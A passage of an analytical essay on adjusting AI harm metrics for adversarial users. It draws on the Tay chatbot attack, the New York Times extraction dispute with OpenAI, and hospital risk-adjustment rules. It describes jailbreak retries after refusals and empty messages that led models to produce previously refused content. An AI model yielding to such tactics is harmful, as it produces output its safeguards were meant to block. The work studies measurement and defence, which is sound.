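In March 2016, Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and the company took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, then a vice president at Microsoft Research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a critical oversight about this one, and that it took full responsibility for not having foreseen it.

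Lee's two claims are compatible. The harm happened that day because of the attack, but Microsoft should answer for it because of the oversight. The attackers revealed a weakness that Tay already had.

Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China, apparently without a comparable disaster. Supporters of adjustment could cite this as a case-mix effect, in which similar systems do well or badly depending on who is talking to them. But to compute the harm expected from a coordinated attack, Microsoft would have needed a baseline success rate for attacks of that kind, and XiaoIce's good record couldn't supply one if nobody had attacked it that way. A new kind of attack has no such baseline, so an estimate based on milder attacks is a guess.

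### The New York Times and OpenAI

In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, unlike in the Tay case, the parties disagree about whether anyone attacked the system. The newspaper sued in December 2023 and attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had apparently reproduced several paragraphs of its articles. OpenAI (2024), asking the court to dismiss parts of the case, replied that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said that getting these results took tens of thousands of attempts with deceptive prompts that exploited a bug and broke the terms of use, and that the prompts had to include parts of the articles they were meant to extract. It added that normal people do not use its products in this way.

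The New York Times (2024) called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of articles, and had needed to only because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. It also disputed the claim about normal people, citing widespread reports of people using ChatGPT to get around paywalls.

In terms of the harm-rate equation, OpenAI was arguing that p is tiny and the newspaper was mostly arguing that a is not zero. Both could be right. They also disagreed about whether a prompt made of an article's opening sentences is an attack or a test, and a classifier would have to label it as one or the other. A developer who adjusts for the adversarial share makes this choice repeatedly and has an interest in calling prompts adversarial.

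OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim copies of text from the works in dispute, or about one per 830,000 conversations. He also sent more than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 of the works, and ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for some of the publishers used over 250 million prompts, along with non-public models and special settings. OpenAI says they extracted text from fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4% of each affected work.

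These figures come from one party and measure different things, so they can't yield a clean estimate of a or b. OpenAI leads with the 24 copies, which give a crude rate that includes whatever attackers happened to be in the sample. It uses that rate to argue that copying is too rare in practice to damage the market for news. Here a developer is making the total-harm argument in its own defence. The argument is reasonable, but a company that relies on its crude rate while attackers are scarce will find it hard to reject that rate once there are more of them.

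A low rate can also mean a large total. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models. If each of them had a single conversation, the same rate would produce about 1,200 copies. Most would be short, since the longest passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words, so even that total might do little damage. The publishers' larger complaint is that chatbots replace their journalism without copying it word for word. CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that the publishers' September 2026 filing quotes OpenAI's head of ChatGPT calling such products "largely substitutive". Substitution comes mainly from ordinary use, so if it is the harm that counts, the adversarial share hardly matters.

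No court has decided whether the newspaper's prompts were an attack. Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss claims of contributory infringement, which would make OpenAI and Microsoft liable for helping users infringe, but at that stage he had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Opinion*, 2025). *NY Times, Other News Orgs Reframe AI Claims In Wake Of Cox* (Weld, 2026) reports that the newspaper later trimmed some of these claims because of a Supreme Court ruling about the internet provider Cox. In August 2026, a judge refused to let the newspaper and the Daily News amend their contributory claims against Microsoft, according to *NYT, Daily News Blocked From Recasting Some AI Claims* (Lidgett, 2026).

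The parties now mainly dispute whether training on news articles is fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling. The judge could decide fair use without deciding who counts as a normal user.

In its 2024 filing, OpenAI argued that nothing in the complaint suggested it had reason to suspect that people were using its products to copy articles. That argument counts against OpenAI if limiting the volume of prohibited prompts is part of its job. If someone sent tens of thousands of such prompts without the company noticing, that points to a gap in how it monitored accounts, regardless of how the model replied.

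### Safeguards that reduce the number of attacks

Monitoring is one of several safeguards that can work without changing how the model answers. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring as separate layers, alongside safety training and the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Companies can also ban accounts and limit each user's number of requests. Much of the benefit of these measures comes from reducing p, which risk adjustment takes as given.

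Suppose the developer of the hypothetical system has money for one improvement. It can hire people to find and ban abusive accounts, which would halve the number of adversarial prompts, or train the model to resist them better, which would halve the share that succeed.

| | Baseline | More bans | More robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
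| Ordinary requests | 980,000 | 980,000 | 980,000 |
| Observed harms | 298 | 198 | 198 |
| Expected harms | 298 | 198 | 298 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.66 |

Either way the developer prevents 100 harmful outputs a month, but the ratio improves only when a better model prevents them. If the company later dismissed the people who ban accounts and attacks tripled, harms would rise sharply while the ratio stayed at 1.0. A manager whose bonus depended on the ratio would therefore have no reason to keep those employees.

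The ratio can even rise when harms fall. Suppose the bans catch only clumsy attackers, whose 10,000 prompts had succeeded 0.2% of the time, and miss skilled ones, whose 10,000 prompts succeed 1.8% of the time. Harms fall from 298 to 278, but the expected number falls further, to 198, because the baseline rate of 1% was an average over both groups. The ratio rises to 1.40, so the developer appears to have got worse even though its bans reduced harm.

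Access rules raise a similar problem. Anthropic expects its model Claude Fable 5 to refuse even some legitimate security work, such as penetration testing, until the company has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". This suggests that a developer who can check its users can safely offer a more permissive model. That developer's adjusted ratio would reflect the extra permissiveness but not the checks that justified it. Access rules also weaken the earlier comparison between a company that vets its customers and one that accepts anyone. The second company faces more attackers partly because it chose to run an open service, though that choice has real benefits for honest users.

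Better counting could fix part of this. When a rate limit blocks a prompt, the developer can still record it as a failed adversarial prompt. If a rate limit rather than a ban had stopped those 10,000 prompts, counting them would keep the expected number at 298, and the ratio would correctly fall to 0.66. But nobody can count the attempts that someone would have made if they hadn't given up after a ban or decided not to open an account. The worked example assumes how many attackers give up, which is an empirical question.

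### Responsibility and diagnosis

Supporters of adjustment can give a good reply to much of this, which is that harm can rise without the model getting worse, even if the developer has a duty to prepare for attacks. The crude rate is the same in the month of the attack campaign and the month of the weaker model, and the developer may be at fault in both. But it should respond to the campaign by looking for abusive accounts, and it should probably withdraw the weaker model. A regulator who wanted to fine the company both times would still need to know the cause before ordering a fix.

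The total-harm argument still holds despite this reply, and it is a strong reason to publish the number of harms and to hold developers to any limit they have promised. But it doesn't rule out computing the adjusted ratio as well, since victims lose nothing when the developer also works out the cause.

The argument from foreseeability is weakened more, because it shows that a developer should be ready for campaigns of some size but not what size, and the AI Act doesn't specify one either. A critic can therefore call any surge foreseeable after the fact. A regulator could fix this by setting a standard in advance, as engineers design a bridge for a stated load. For example, it might require the hypothetical system to stay under 500 harmful outputs per million requests even when 6% of requests are adversarial. If the harm rate on ordinary requests stayed the same, the attack success rate would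 have to be below about 0.68%, and the baseline system, at 1%, would fail before any campaign began. But this test holds the adversarial share fixed, so making the duty to prepare precise leads back to a kind of adjustment.

The reply barely addresses the point about bans and access rules. Separating the model's behaviour from the number of attackers helps in judging the model, but a company's defences also include the people and rules that keep attackers out. An adjusted ratio leaves out much of their effect, so a company that presented it as a measure of its overall safety would be claiming too much. That doesn't make the crude rate a good measure, because it also changes with news, fashion and other things no safeguard controls. The company's actions account for only part of the attack volume, and a single figure for the adversarial share doesn't show how much.

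## The clinical rule: adjust only for what care has not influenced

Hospitals have a similar problem, because the care they give can affect how sick their patients are. A patient may be gravely ill because he arrived that way or because the staff made him worse, and only his condition on arrival justifies expecting a higher death rate. People who measure hospitals therefore decide separately whether to adjust for each risk factor. The same approach to AI would mean adjusting for some features of the traffic and not others.

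CMS, the US Medicare agency, stated in its 2017 guide the basic rule that risk factors should be present at the start of care. Otherwise an analyst may adjust for problems caused by the deficient care being measured. CMS uses kidney failure as an example in *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification in Quality Measurement* (2023). A hospital that admits many patients with failing kidneys should have a higher expected number of deaths. But if poor care made a patient's kidneys fail after admission, adjusting for the failure would give the hospital credit for treating a sicker patient, even though its own care had made him sicker.

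The rule applies to outcomes such as death, which even excellent care can't always prevent. CMS doesn't adjust measures of process, such as whether surgical patients received the correct antibiotic. It limits those measures to patients who should receive the treatment and expects all of them to get it. The National Quality Forum is a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality. Its *Developing and Testing Risk Adjustment Models for Social and Functional Status-Related Risk* (2022) similarly advises against adjusting "never events" (serious, largely preventable harms) for patients' poverty or disability, because these events indicate a fault in the hospital's safety systems whoever the patient is.

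### How a bad first day can improve a unit's figures

Intensive care shows most clearly why timing matters. Many units use a severity score called APACHE II, which combines 12 physiological measurements with the patient's diagnosis and long-term health to predict the chance of dying in hospital. For each measurement, staff normally enter the worst value from the patient's first 24 hours in the unit. Adding up the predictions for all patients gives the unit's expected number of deaths.

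Shann, Pearson and Slater (1997), in *Paediatric index of mortality (PIM)*, argued against using scores of this kind to compare units. Suppose two units each admit 1,000 patients who, on arrival, have a 15% chance of dying. Staff in the good unit stabilise their patients quickly, the readings get no worse, and 150 patients die. Staff in the bad unit respond slowly when blood pressure falls. Their patients deteriorate during the first day, and 200 die.

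A score based on admission readings predicts 150 deaths in each unit, so the bad unit has an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.33. A score based on the worst readings of the first day also reflects the deterioration. If it predicts 200 deaths in the bad unit, the ratio there is 1.0, the same as in the good unit. The bad unit's mistakes have raised its expected deaths by as much as they raised its actual deaths, so its high death rate looks like the result of having sicker patients.

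Shann and colleagues' alternative for children uses eight variables, all collected at admission. They developed it on data from four units, tested it on four others, and then refitted it to all 5,695 children. Given one child who died and one who survived, the final score would assign the higher risk to the child who died about 90% of the time. The score therefore predicted deaths well without using anything that happened after admission.

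Ho, Dobb and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of admission and worst 24-hour Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation*, measured how much the timing changes the result. They calculated APACHE II twice for every patient, using records of 11,107 admissions over 11 years to one intensive care unit, at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia.

| | Admission values | Worst values in first 24 hours |
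|---|---|---|
| Mean APACHE II score | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| Predicted hospital mortality | 15.5% | 19.3% |
| Observed hospital mortality | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio (95% interval) | 1.05 (1.00–1.10) | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) |

Both columns cover the same patients and deaths. The unit did slightly worse than expected with admission values and 16% better than expected with worst values, a difference of about 420 expected deaths.

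The Perth results don't show that the unit harmed its patients and that the worst-value score hid the harm. The worst reading of the day can't be better than the reading on admission, so using worst values would raise predicted mortality even in a perfect unit. Some very ill people also get worse for a time whatever care they receive. Ho and colleagues also put the admission values into an equation published in 1985 for use with worst values. An equation fitted to admission values would probably have predicted more deaths from the same readings, which would have lowered the 1.05.

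The equation's age is another problem. Neither version fitted the Perth data well, and the worst-value version predicted far too many deaths among the highest-risk patients. Ho and colleagues had only one unit, so they could not test Shann and colleagues' argument directly. That would require comparing several units to see whether the gap between the two ratios is wider where first-day care is worse. Ho and colleagues do show that changing when the readings are taken can change a ratio by about 20%, which is easily enough to change a unit's reputation.

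Worst-value scores are still used partly for practical reasons. According to Ho and colleagues, when researchers developed the next version of APACHE, the worst values were missing from the records less often than the admission values and explained more of the variation in deaths. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model for a multi-registry intensive care unit benchmarking federated analysis* notes that APACHE II remains in wide use, and uses it to compare units. But a factor's predictive power is a poor guide to whether to adjust for it. It would be wrong to adjust for a complication that the staff caused, even though it may predict death better than any condition the patient arrived with.

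Even the start of care is hard to define. CMS gives "within 24 hours of admission" as an example, but Shann and colleagues reject that window. Both may be right in their own settings. On an ordinary ward, a day may be too short for poor care to cause most long-term conditions, whereas intensive care staff can save or lose a patient within hours. The latest safe time to measure a risk factor therefore depends on how fast care could have changed it.

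### Separating earlier illness from complications

Most hospital measures rely on billing records, which list a patient's diagnoses but don't always show when each condition began. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* (Triche, Xin and colleagues, 2021) describes how CMS has dealt with this. CMS's measures use diagnoses from the 12 months before admission and from the stay itself. If a diagnosis appears only on the bill for the stay, the patient may have arrived with the condition or developed it in hospital. CMS usually ignored any such diagnosis that could be a complication of care.

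This keeps hospitals from benefiting from their own mistakes, but it's unfair to a hospital whose patients arrive with serious conditions that nobody had recorded. Since 2007, CMS has required most hospitals to mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission. An analyst can use those marks to count the conditions patients arrived with and leave out the ones they acquired in the hospital.

Triche and colleagues added the marks to six CMS measures, covering deaths and readmissions after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia between 2015 and 2018. For heart attack deaths, the average number of other illnesses counted per patient rose from 6.5 to 7.1. The chance that the model would assign a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived rose from about 73% to 77%. About 27% of hospitals moved to a different fifth of the ranking. The marks had much less effect on the readmission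 measures, where about nine in ten hospitals stayed in the same fifth.

This method's weakness is that hospitals fill in the marks themselves. A hospital that records a complication as present on admission raises its own expected number of deaths, and Triche and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals may do this if their payments depend on it. They didn't check the marks against medical records. They cite one earlier study in which the marks agreed with a separate review of the records in 74.3% of cases, and an Australian study in which they agreed in 93.4%. A third study found that errors in the marks had little effect on hospitals' rankings, but the error rate may rise when more money is at stake.

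### Conditions that staff can treat

A condition can be present at the start of care and still be one that good staff could manage. In *Adjusting Client-Level Risks Impacts on Home Care Organization Ranking*, Wagner, Schaffert and Dratva (2021) compared Swiss home care organisations on how often their clients developed urinary incontinence or had it worsen. Nurses assess each client repeatedly, and the researchers took the risk factors from an assessment made before the one that showed the outcome. They still left out delirium and constipation, because clinical guidelines indicate that nurses can manage both, and they treated these conditions as signs of poor care rather than of risk.

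Wagner and colleagues wanted to avoid "over-adjustment", which they define as unwittingly adjusting away poor practice. They concede that people can dispute which conditions nurses are able to influence, particularly in home care, where nurses have less control than in a hospital. For instance, the final model includes unsteady gait, which nurses may be able to influence. Such choices can affect the rankings. Adjusting for the eight factors they chose moved 14 of 70 organisations into a different third of the table.

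Other researchers do adjust for conditions that care can influence. Lipska, Altaf and colleagues (2023), in *Adjustment for Social Risk Factors in a Measure of Clinician Quality*, developed a measure for CMS of how often patients with several chronic conditions need unplanned hospital admission. They adjust for diabetes, depression and chronic lung disease, all of which doctors can and should treat. The measure counts the conditions a patient has at the start of the year but ignores any changes during it. If doctors manage a patient's diabetes well enough to keep her out of hospital, the observed number of admissions falls while the expected number stays the same, so their scores improve. The paper describes the model as "designed to reflect their success rather than adjust for it".

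Lipska and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. A condition shouldn't be excluded just because staff can treat it. The expected number reflects average treatment, so anyone who treats the condition better or worse than average will still stand out. By that reasoning, Wagner and colleagues could have kept delirium.

A better reason to leave delirium out is that the organisation's care may have helped cause it. Home care nurses reassess clients every three to six months, so the assessment that supplied the risk factors was often not the client's first. If a nurse recorded delirium at a routine follow-up, the organisation was already looking after that client when the delirium began. The same reason would apply to an unsteady gait that developed under the organisation's care. Taking risk factors only from the intake assessment would solve the problem, but it would leave fewer clients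 to study and older information about them.

### The dispute over poor patients

Poverty, lack of education and poor English are also present when a patient arrives, and patients with these disadvantages tend to do worse. American health researchers have argued for years about whether to adjust for them. The National Quality Forum prohibited it until 2014 because it feared that adjustment would hide unequal care, then allowed it on a trial basis from 2015. At the end of 2022, after consulting widely, the Forum still reported strong disagreement.

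Supporters say that without adjustment, hospitals serving poor areas lose money because of outcomes that good care can't fully prevent, and other hospitals may avoid poor patients as a result. Opponents reply that adjustment raises the number of complications expected among the poor, and so accepts a lower standard of care for them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality sides with the opponents, writing in *Making Adjustments to Health Care Quality Scores* that adjusting for income, education or insurance would "essentially bury information" about disparities.

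The National Quality Forum's 2014 working draft, *Risk Adjustment and Sociodemographic Factors*, tests that claim with invented figures for three hospitals. After adjustment for illness, 1% of patients at low social risk die across all hospitals, compared with 5% of those at high social risk.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients (death rate) | 800 (1%) | 200 (1%) | 200 (1.25%) |
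| High-risk patients (death rate) | 200 (10%) | 800 (5%) | 800 (7%) |
| Death rate before social adjustment | 2.8% | 4.2% | 5.85% |
| Expected deaths | 18 | 42 | 42 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

Before adjustment, Hospital A looks best, although its disadvantaged patients die at twice the usual rate. It has so few of them that their deaths barely affect its total. After adjustment it looks worst, so in this example the adjustment exposes poor care for disadvantaged patients.

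This is a good answer to the claim that adjustment must conceal worse care for the poor, but it doesn't address the opponents' best point, which is that the adjustment compares each hospital with the average, and the average itself may be bad. Suppose that poor patients get somewhat worse care nearly everywhere, and that with equal care only 3% of them would die instead of 5%. Hospital B's expected number of deaths would then be 26, and its ratio would be 1.62. The usual calculation gives Hospital B a ratio of 1.00 because the hospital treats disadvantaged patients no worse than other hospitals do. So the disagreement is largely about why the poor do worse. The 5% is a fair expectation only to the extent that poverty harms them in ways hospitals can't affect, rather than hospitals treating them worse.

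### Adjust or stratify

CMS's guidance distinguishes between factors that are independent of the quality of care and factors that are not. Its *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification Overview* explains that a factor is independent if clinicians treat patients with and without it the same, and those who have it still do worse. Age is the usual example. CMS's *Risk Adjustment/Stratification Procedures* directs measure designers to adjust for independent factors and to stratify by the others.

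Stratifying the three hospitals would mean publishing separate death rates for patients at low and high social risk. Readers would then see Hospital A's 10% and the gap between 1% and 5% across all hospitals, which no hospital's ratio shows. However, separate rates need enough patients in each group, and they don't produce a single number for setting a payment. If nobody has recorded the relevant factor for individual patients, CMS suggests grouping similar hospitals instead. Medicare's programme for reducing readmissions does something close to this by comparing each hospital with others that have a similar proportion of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

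Social factors are difficult to adjust for because their effects usually depend partly on care. The National Quality Forum gives the example of language. A patient's language is a fact about the patient, and so a candidate for adjustment, but providing an interpreter is part of care. Death rates reflect both. The average result for patients who speak little English includes patients at hospitals with good interpreters and at hospitals with none, so adjusting for language also partly adjusts for missing interpreters.

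CMS therefore treats adjustment for social risk as a separate decision for each measure, and Lipska and colleagues describe one such decision in detail. They considered three social factors for their measure of hospital admissions, using data on 4.7 million patients. After adjustment for age and health, patients on both Medicare and Medicaid had 11% more admissions than others. Patients in the most deprived quarter of areas had 8% more, and those in areas with the fewest specialist doctors had 5% more.

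CMS adjusted for the two area factors but not for whether a patient was on Medicaid, which predicted admissions best of the three. The experts and clinicians whom Lipska and colleagues consulted broadly agreed that a doctor can't do much about a neighbourhood. They were more divided over Medicaid patients, whose extra risk some thought a doctor could reduce. Several practices with many Medicaid patients scored very well, which gives that view some support. The choice made little practical difference. Scores with and without the Medicaid factor were almost perfectly correlated, though about 14% of practices would have moved up or down by a tenth of the ranking.

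The decision also rested on a separate bonus for doctors with complex patients, which was meant to compensate those who treat many poor people. Lipska and colleagues cite a study that found the bonus did little to offset these doctors' lower payments. CMS still went further towards adjustment than its parent department's planning office, which had advised in 2020 against adjusting any outcome measure for social risk.

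The US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, proposed a way to meet both concerns. According to the American Hospital Association's *NASEM issues final report on accounting for social risk factors in Medicare payment*, they favoured basing hospital payments on scores adjusted for social risk, or adjusting the payments directly, while publishing stratified results. This protects the budgets of hospitals in poor areas and keeps unequal outcomes visible. Payment was still disputed in 2025, when the advocacy group Families USA, in *IPPS FY2026 Stakeholder Sign On*, opposed a CMS proposal to remove an adjustment that supported hospitals serving disadvantaged patients.

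### When earlier care shaped the patient

The start-of-care rule applies to the start of a single episode, but many patients have been treated by the same provider before. Suppose a hospital's drug error damages a woman's kidneys in March, and she returns in October with a heart attack. Medicare's measures count any diagnosis from the previous 12 months as an earlier illness, so her kidney damage raises the hospital's expected number of deaths even though the hospital caused it. Marking diagnoses as present on admission doesn't help, because the kidney damage was present when she returned.

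A similar problem arises within a single hospital stay. Ihalainen, Pölkki and colleagues (2026), in *Severity of Illness and Mortality According to Time of Admission to Intensive Care*, studied 25 Finnish intensive care units because they suspected that understaffed wards were missing warning signs at night. If so, patients who reach intensive care in the morning may be sicker because ward staff referred them late. Adjusting for their condition on arrival would still be fair to the intensive care unit, which had no part in the delay, but too generous to the hospital, whose wards caused it. The right starting point for the adjustment therefore depends on whether the unit or the hospital is being judged.

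Earlier care can also distort the figures in the other direction. *The effect of treatment and clinical course during Emergency Department stay* (2022) raises the possibility that treatment in the emergency department changes the risk that a severity score later predicts. A patient whom emergency doctors have stabilised may look healthier on reaching intensive care, which lowers his predicted risk and raises the hospital's ratio if he dies. A hospital that stabilises patients well in the emergency department could then look worse than one that leaves this to intensive care.

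Moving the measurement back to the patient's first contact with the hospital would remove some of these errors. But the earlier the measurement, the less useful it is for estimating how ill the patient was when the episode began, which is what the adjustment is meant to account for. If a family doctor has seen a patient for 20 years, there may be no useful measurement from before the care started.

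A provider's reputation can influence what condition its patients are in when they first arrive. A clinic known for prescribing opioids freely will attract people who are already addicted, much as a chatbot known for weak safeguards might attract attackers. Because the addiction is present at the first visit, the timing rule permits adjusting for it, which raises the clinic's expected number of overdoses even though its own prescribing attracted those patients. A heart surgeon known for her skill also attracts high-risk patients, and in her case adjustment is plainly fair, since without it her skill would make her results look worse. The timing rule can't distinguish the two cases, because both groups of patients had their conditions before they arrived. To treat the cases differently, someone has to judge whether the conduct that attracted the patients was itself bad care.

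## Which features of traffic are fixed before the model answers

The start-of-care rule doesn't establish why attackers come to a service, but it is more useful once they have arrived. In a single conversation, the model's first reply is the equivalent of the start of care. Whatever was true of the user or the request before that reply is like a patient's condition on admission. Features that appear later may partly result from the model's replies, just as a bad first day in intensive care can make a unit's patients look sicker than they were when they arrived. Nobody appears to have published such a rule for AI traffic, so this one is extended from the clinical rule.

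A developer might use any of seven features to decide which traffic is adversarial:

| Feature | Could the model have influenced it? | Is it safe to adjust for? |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Not within that conversation, though an earlier refusal may have prompted it | Yes, if repeat attempts count once |
| Topic | Not at the first message, but later turns can follow the model's replies | Yes, if taken from the first message |
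| Account age | No, but the company's bans can change it | Yes for judging the model, less so for judging the company |
| Past flags on the account | Yes, in earlier conversations | Only flags from before the model's release |
| Retries after a refusal | Yes | No |
| Escalation after partial compliance | Yes | No |
| Labels that use the model's reply | Yes, directly | No |

### What the user brings

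The first message is the best starting point because the user writes it before the model has said anything, and it carries a lot of information. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied 15 models using two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. One of them was a dated version of GPT-4 Turbo. Among conversations whose first message a moderation tool rated at least slightly risky, the model refused 8.4% in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Since that version stayed the same while people used it, the most likely explanation for the increase is that people were asking it for different things.

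But the first message in a conversation isn't always the person's first attempt, because someone the model refuses can paste the same prompt into a new conversation. Kireyev paired refused conversations with answered ones that had very similar openings. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of the pairs came from a single network address, so the same person had probably tried more than once. Some of these people presumably tried again because the model had refused them.

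Topic is also safe to adjust for if the analyst assigns it only from what the user wrote before the model answered. If the analyst uses the whole transcript, the adjustment partly reflects how the model replied. For example, a romantic story that drifts into explicit scenes could be labeled sexual content partly because of what the model wrote.

A model doesn't affect the age of the accounts that use it, but a company can lower the ages in its traffic by banning people who then open new accounts. This doesn't matter much for measuring how well the model resists attack. But if the aim is to measure how well the company protects the public, the company's expected harm rate shouldn't be raised because of new accounts that partly result from its own bans. Account age is probably a weak predictor of adversarial prompts anyway, since most new accounts belong to honest newcomers.

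An account's past flags depend partly on the model under review, much as a patient's medical history can depend on the hospital under review. If a weaker model lets more attacks through, the developer will flag more accounts. The next month, a larger share of traffic will come from flagged accounts, so the expected number of harms will rise, just as the kidney damage the hospital caused in March raised its expected deaths in October. The developer can avoid this by using only flags from before the model's release, but those go out of date, and new accounts have none.

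### What people do after a refusal

A refusal makes some people leave and others try harder. Kireyev mainly wanted to measure how many leave. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request for fan fiction appeared word for word in ten conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it in nine. Kireyev estimated the effect of the refusal itself by comparing what users did after near-identical prompts that were refused or answered. In seven of the 13 samples with enough data, a refusal cut the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

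Most users who continue after a refusal keep pushing. Kireyev had a language model sort 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried jailbreak-style tactics. Only 6.5% of follow-ups to an answer used such tactics. The comparison isn't matched for the prompt, so part of the gap exists because models refuse the people who were most likely to try a jailbreak anyway. The two collections come from free research sites, which attract enthusiasts and testers, so ordinary customers may give up sooner.

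The net effect of refusals on the number of attacks is uncertain. For GPT-4 Turbo's January 2024 version, Kireyev's figures imply that about 21% of refused users wrote again, and that about 31% of them would have done so if the model had answered. Combining those rates with the share of follow-up messages that are jailbreak-style across all models gives roughly 4.2 such messages per 100 refusals and 2.0 per 100 answers, so refusing would roughly double jailbreak attempts even though about a third fewer users would write again.

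In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and in a spot check the model often then produced what it had just refused. A classifier that reads one message at a time would detect nothing adversarial in an empty message, so it would class the resulting harm as ordinary even though the harm came from an attack.

### Why partial answers raise the count too

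Partial compliance means giving general information while withholding the details that would make it usable. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies and preferred partial compliance to other ways of turning down a request. The study measured what people thought of the replies, not what they did next. Its result gives developers who want to annoy fewer users a reason to replace refusals with partial answers, but a partial answer gives an attacker information to build on.

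*TRACE* (2026), a method for grading multi-turn attacks, has a category for users who use the model's earlier replies, refusals or concessions to pursue the same harmful aim. A grader has to read what the model said to apply this category. Neither study measures how often partial answers lead to escalation, so the evidence on escalation is more limited than the evidence on retries.

Firm refusals and partial compliance can therefore both increase the number of adversarial turns, and a count of turns doesn't show which one caused the increase. Suppose the hypothetical system's 20,000 adversarial prompts come from 10,000 attackers, who each send two prompts in one conversation. The developer then considers two new models, and each attacker would send four prompts to either one. The firmer model refuses more often, so people retry, and only 0.5% of prompts succeed. The softer model gives partial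 answers, so people escalate, and 1% of prompts succeed, as before.

| | Baseline | Firmer model | Softer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Adversarial prompts | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Observed harms, including 98 from ordinary requests | 298 | 298 | 498 |
| Expected harms, counting turns | 298 | 498 | 498 |
| Ratio, counting turns | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
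| Expected harms, counting conversations | 298 | 298 | 298 |
| Ratio, counting conversations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.67 |

The per-turn harm rate makes the firmer model appear to have cut harm by 40%, although the attackers got as many harmful outputs as before. It makes the softer model appear unchanged, although the attackers got twice as many. The per-conversation rate gives the right answer in both cases.

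If the firmer model's own refusals produced the extra prompts, those prompts shouldn't raise its expected number of harms. A developer could fairly complain that the model then gets no credit for withstanding twice as many prompts. The attack success rate does reflect this, and the developer can publish it next to the ratio.

### Turns, conversations and accounts

An analyst who counts conversations must still decide how to label each one. They could call a conversation adversarial if its first message is, or if any message is, which means labelling it by its worst turn. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes safety tests of a language model, uses multi-turn conversations that each contain at least one harmful turn. That is a sensible way to build a test set. In live traffic, labelling by the worst turn would have the same problem as using the worst reading of the first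 24 hours, because a model that lets conversations drift will have more conversations with a bad turn.

Labelling by the first message has the opposite weakness, because it misses attackers who begin innocently and work up to what they want. If every extra attacker in the campaign month did this, all the extra conversations would be labelled ordinary, the expected number would hardly change, and the ratio would be about 2.3 instead of 1.0. So a worst-turn label can hide a real decline, while a first-message label can raise a false alarm, which wastes effort but at least gets investigated.

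Counting accounts deals better with persistent users. The largest sample in Kireyev's study has 36,410 conversations from 4,483 network addresses, about eight each, and 93% of the conversations came from addresses that appear more than once. Counting each account once prevents a user from inflating the adversarial share by trying the same thing in eight conversations. But a business account may serve thousands of people, and one attacker may hold dozens of accounts. A single account can also use a script to send thousands of different prompts, and this method would still count it as one attacker.

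A reasonable compromise is to count conversations by their first message and to group repeats of the same request from the same account within, for example, a week. Each group counts as one adversarial conversation, but any harm from later attempts still counts in the observed number. A script that sends one working prompt thousands of times would therefore raise the ratio sharply. That seems right only if the ratio is meant to evaluate account limits as well as the model.

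### When the label depends on the reply

The worst mistake is to use the model's reply to judge whether the request was an attack. Developers could easily do this without noticing, because a harmful reply is the clearest sign that something was wrong with the request.

In the weaker-model month, 596 of the 20,000 adversarial prompts succeed instead of 200, and the true ratio is 2.33. Suppose the detector tags every successful attack but only 2% of the refused ones, and makes no mistakes on ordinary requests. In the baseline month it tags the 200 successes and 396 of the 19,800 refused attacks, or 596 requests in all, so the harm rate among tagged requests is 200 / 596, or 33.6%. In the weaker-model month it tags the 596 successes and 388 of the 19,404 refused attacks, or 984 in all. At the baseline rate, the expected number of harms is 330 from tagged requests plus 98 from everything else,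 or 428. The actual number is 596 + 98, or 694, so the ratio of actual to expected harms is 1.62, below the true ratio of 2.33.

| Refused attacks tagged | Tagged in baseline month | Harm rate among tagged | Tagged in weaker-model month | Expected harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 298 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 10,100 | 1.98% | 10,298 | 302 | 2.30 |
| 2% | 596 | 33.6% | 984 | 428 | 1.62 |
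| None | 200 | 100% | 596 | 694 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the decline disappears completely. Every tagged request is a successful attack by definition, so when successes triple, the apparent number of attacks also triples, and the developer can attribute the increase to attackers.

If s is the fraction of refused attacks that the detector tags, and attackers send the same number of prompts as before, the number tagged changes by a factor of

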